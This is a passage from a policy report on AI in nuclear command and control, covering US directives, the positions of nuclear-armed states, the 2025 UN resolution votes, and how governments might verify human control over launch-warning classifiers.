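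In 2023, members of both chambers of Congress introduced a bill that would have had more force. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill did not pass, and it would not have covered warning software either.

In October 2024, the Biden White House issued a framework that prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. This turned the posture review's promise into an instruction to agencies. But a president can withdraw it without congressional approval, and the framework explained "informing" no more clearly than the review had.

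Pentagon Directive 3000.09 contains much more about testing. Its January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. After any later change, they must run regression tests and examine any new behavior. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in an emergency. McGuire still cited the directive as current policy during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons in early 2026.

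The directive's testing rules would be useful for a launch classifier because retraining it would trigger new tests. But the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover warning software. The Air Force's manual on nuclear software does not cover it either.

The directive also requires less human involvement than the posture review does. "Human judgment" can mean that a commander chooses when and where to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets. Su and colleagues describe this as a weaker requirement than the one the United States sets for nuclear use.

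### Where the nuclear-armed states stand

The table shows each government's stated position and how it voted on the draft of resolution 80/23, on AI in NC3, which a UN committee approved in November 2025.

| State | Public position on AI and nuclear use | Opposed the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times, and the 2022 working paper | Yes |
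| France | The 2022 working paper | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use | No |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the 2024 blueprint on human control and involvement | No |
| Russia | No clear official stance | Yes |
| India | No clear official stance | No |
| Israel | No clear official stance | Yes |
| North Korea | No clear official stance | Yes |

Su and colleagues judged in October 2025 that the last four had not taken a clear position. Russia has come closest to doing so. In December 2024 General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based nuclear missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied AI even for routine tasks. Russia could revise that judgment as the technology improves. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has also rejected the idea of "meaningful" human control.

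Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use. A false report from a launch classifier could therefore appear to meet that condition, even if a person made the final decision.

India has published its chain of nuclear authority but not a policy on AI. Only a political council can authorize nuclear use, and an executive council gives it the information for that decision. Under a pledge like the American one, software that supports the executive council would count as "informing" the decision. Retired Indian officers have called for human oversight, but they don't speak for the government.

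Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it will control them. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers have orders in advance rather than that a machine decides, but the law is still hard to reconcile with other governments' pledges of human control.

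China has made a promise, but a weak one. Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to obtain it and got the same sentence in both governments' summaries of the meeting, which he "wouldn't call" an agreement. China could run its warning system automatically up to the moment its leadership decides without contradicting either summary. Vaddi adds that a firmer commitment would require each side to understand how the other is bringing AI into its forces, which both keep secret.

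### The United Nations votes

Mexico proposed the resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on November 6, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear weapon state voted for it, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes.

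Britain, France and the United States opposed the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), although all three had already promised human control and the text takes note of earlier pledges. It attributes the "informing and executing" wording only to Britain and France, even though the United States also signed the paper containing it, and cites the United States only for the narrower statement with China.

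One likely reason is the scope of the text, since the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, not only over decisions. Read literally, that includes the software that filters hot spots and routes messages. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to report on them voluntarily, and it called the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could accept human control over launch decisions and still object to these broader terms.

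The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes its delegation's public explanation, which warned against a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". The full Assembly passed the companion resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations lists neither Britain nor France among those against or abstaining. Britain and France therefore probably objected to the nuclear text rather than to UN discussion of military AI.

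Countries without nuclear weapons have also raised the issue under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In papers for the treaty's 2026 review conference, one group that included Austria warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation". Another, the Stockholm Initiative, listed design flaws, biased data and misuse among the ways AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so even a strong agreement under it would not bind them.

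A conference on the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons ended on December 4, 2026, and the nuclear powers stayed away from that too. Seventy-five countries there called for human control over nuclear weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). Calls for human control are therefore broadest among governments without nuclear weapons.

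### Can governments check each other?

Lin thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear systems, because they could not check whether others were complying. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine construction, but AI development happens indoors, and much of it is civilian. Inspectors inside a command center could not tell what a computer was doing unless they saw the code it was running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Each side would also have to give up useful technology without knowing whether the other had done so.

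A neural network makes inspection harder still. If Russia let American inspectors copy the weights of the classifier it uses to detect missile launches, they could run tests on it, but they could not read its logic from the weights, and operators could install a different file after the inspectors left. Copying the weights would be the most useful inspection for checking the component, but Russia would have good reason to refuse, since anyone with a copy could search for launches that the classifier fails to detect.

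Lin's argument is strongest for AI that could help one country destroy another's forces, such as software that finds submarines, because a government that cheated on a ban would gain an advantage over its rivals. But a government that breaks a promise to keep a person between a warning and a launch also risks a war started by its own false alarm, so such a promise may hold even if nobody can check it. It is least reliable for a government that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike, for the reasons given earlier.

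People are also easier to observe than code. Invited inspectors could watch an exercise and see that no launch order left the command center until an officer acted. But they could not rule out a second, automatic route that operators had switched off for the exercise, so Lin's objection would still apply to any claim that no automation exists.

Supporters of agreements mostly propose measures that do not depend on inspection. Su and colleagues suggest that governments clarify what human control means for each nuclear function, agree on principles for testing and regular review, and discuss which features of AI they find destabilizing. The UN resolution adds publishing national policies to these measures. The table shows how these ideas apply to the launch classifier.

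| Measure | What it would show about the classifier | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Whether rejecting a hot spot counts as "informing" a decision | Whether the classifier works |
| Common test standards | What a government means when it says that the classifier passed | Whether the test took place, and whether the data were realistic |
| Published declarations | The role the government says it has, such as second reader or filter | Whether the installed system matches |
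| Exchanges of practice | How the other side's experts test software and train crews | Whether the warning center follows their advice |
| Inspection with access to code | Which file was running that day | What runs afterwards, and how it would behave in an attack |

The other measures depend on shared definitions. If Washington counts the filtering of sensor data as "informing" and Beijing does not, the same declaration would mean different things in each country. Definitions would also help in the United States, where program managers currently have no official answer on whether the posture review covers a launch classifier.

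A test standard could be specific without revealing secrets. Governments could agree, for example, that a claim about false alarms must state the number of harmless events in the test, the number of errors, whether an independent organization held the data, and whether the result applies to the current version of the system. Every government would then interpret a report of 30,000 harmless events without an error in the same way. Other governments would still have to take the report on trust, but a domestic reviewer with clearance could use the standard to check it, so the standard would be useful even if no foreign government believed the result.

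Declarations work best when they describe specific arrangements rather than intentions. A promise that "humans will remain in control" commits a government to very little. A government could instead pledge that officers will always have a display of sensor data that the AI has not filtered, or that no one will raise the alert level on the classifier's output alone. Either pledge would give legislators and inspectors general something definite to ask about. Foreign intelligence services might also learn of a serious breach, as they sometimes learn of other military secrets. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 article in Arms Control Today, likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

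States have already begun to exchange practices on a small scale. Experts from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes met online in June 2024 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Such meetings can spread good methods, like planting errors to test a crew, without any state revealing its warning system's weaknesses. They would be most useful to states that are building their first large early-warning networks and have not yet settled their procedures.

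Su and colleagues also propose adapting crisis hotlines, such as the one that has linked Moscow and Washington since 1963. A hotline could help officers judge a particular alarm, though it provides no evidence about the classifier. In 1995, the Russian radar crew might have learned from a quick call that the Norwegian rocket was harmless. But the call would have to fit into the same few minutes as every other step, and the officers would have to believe the answer.
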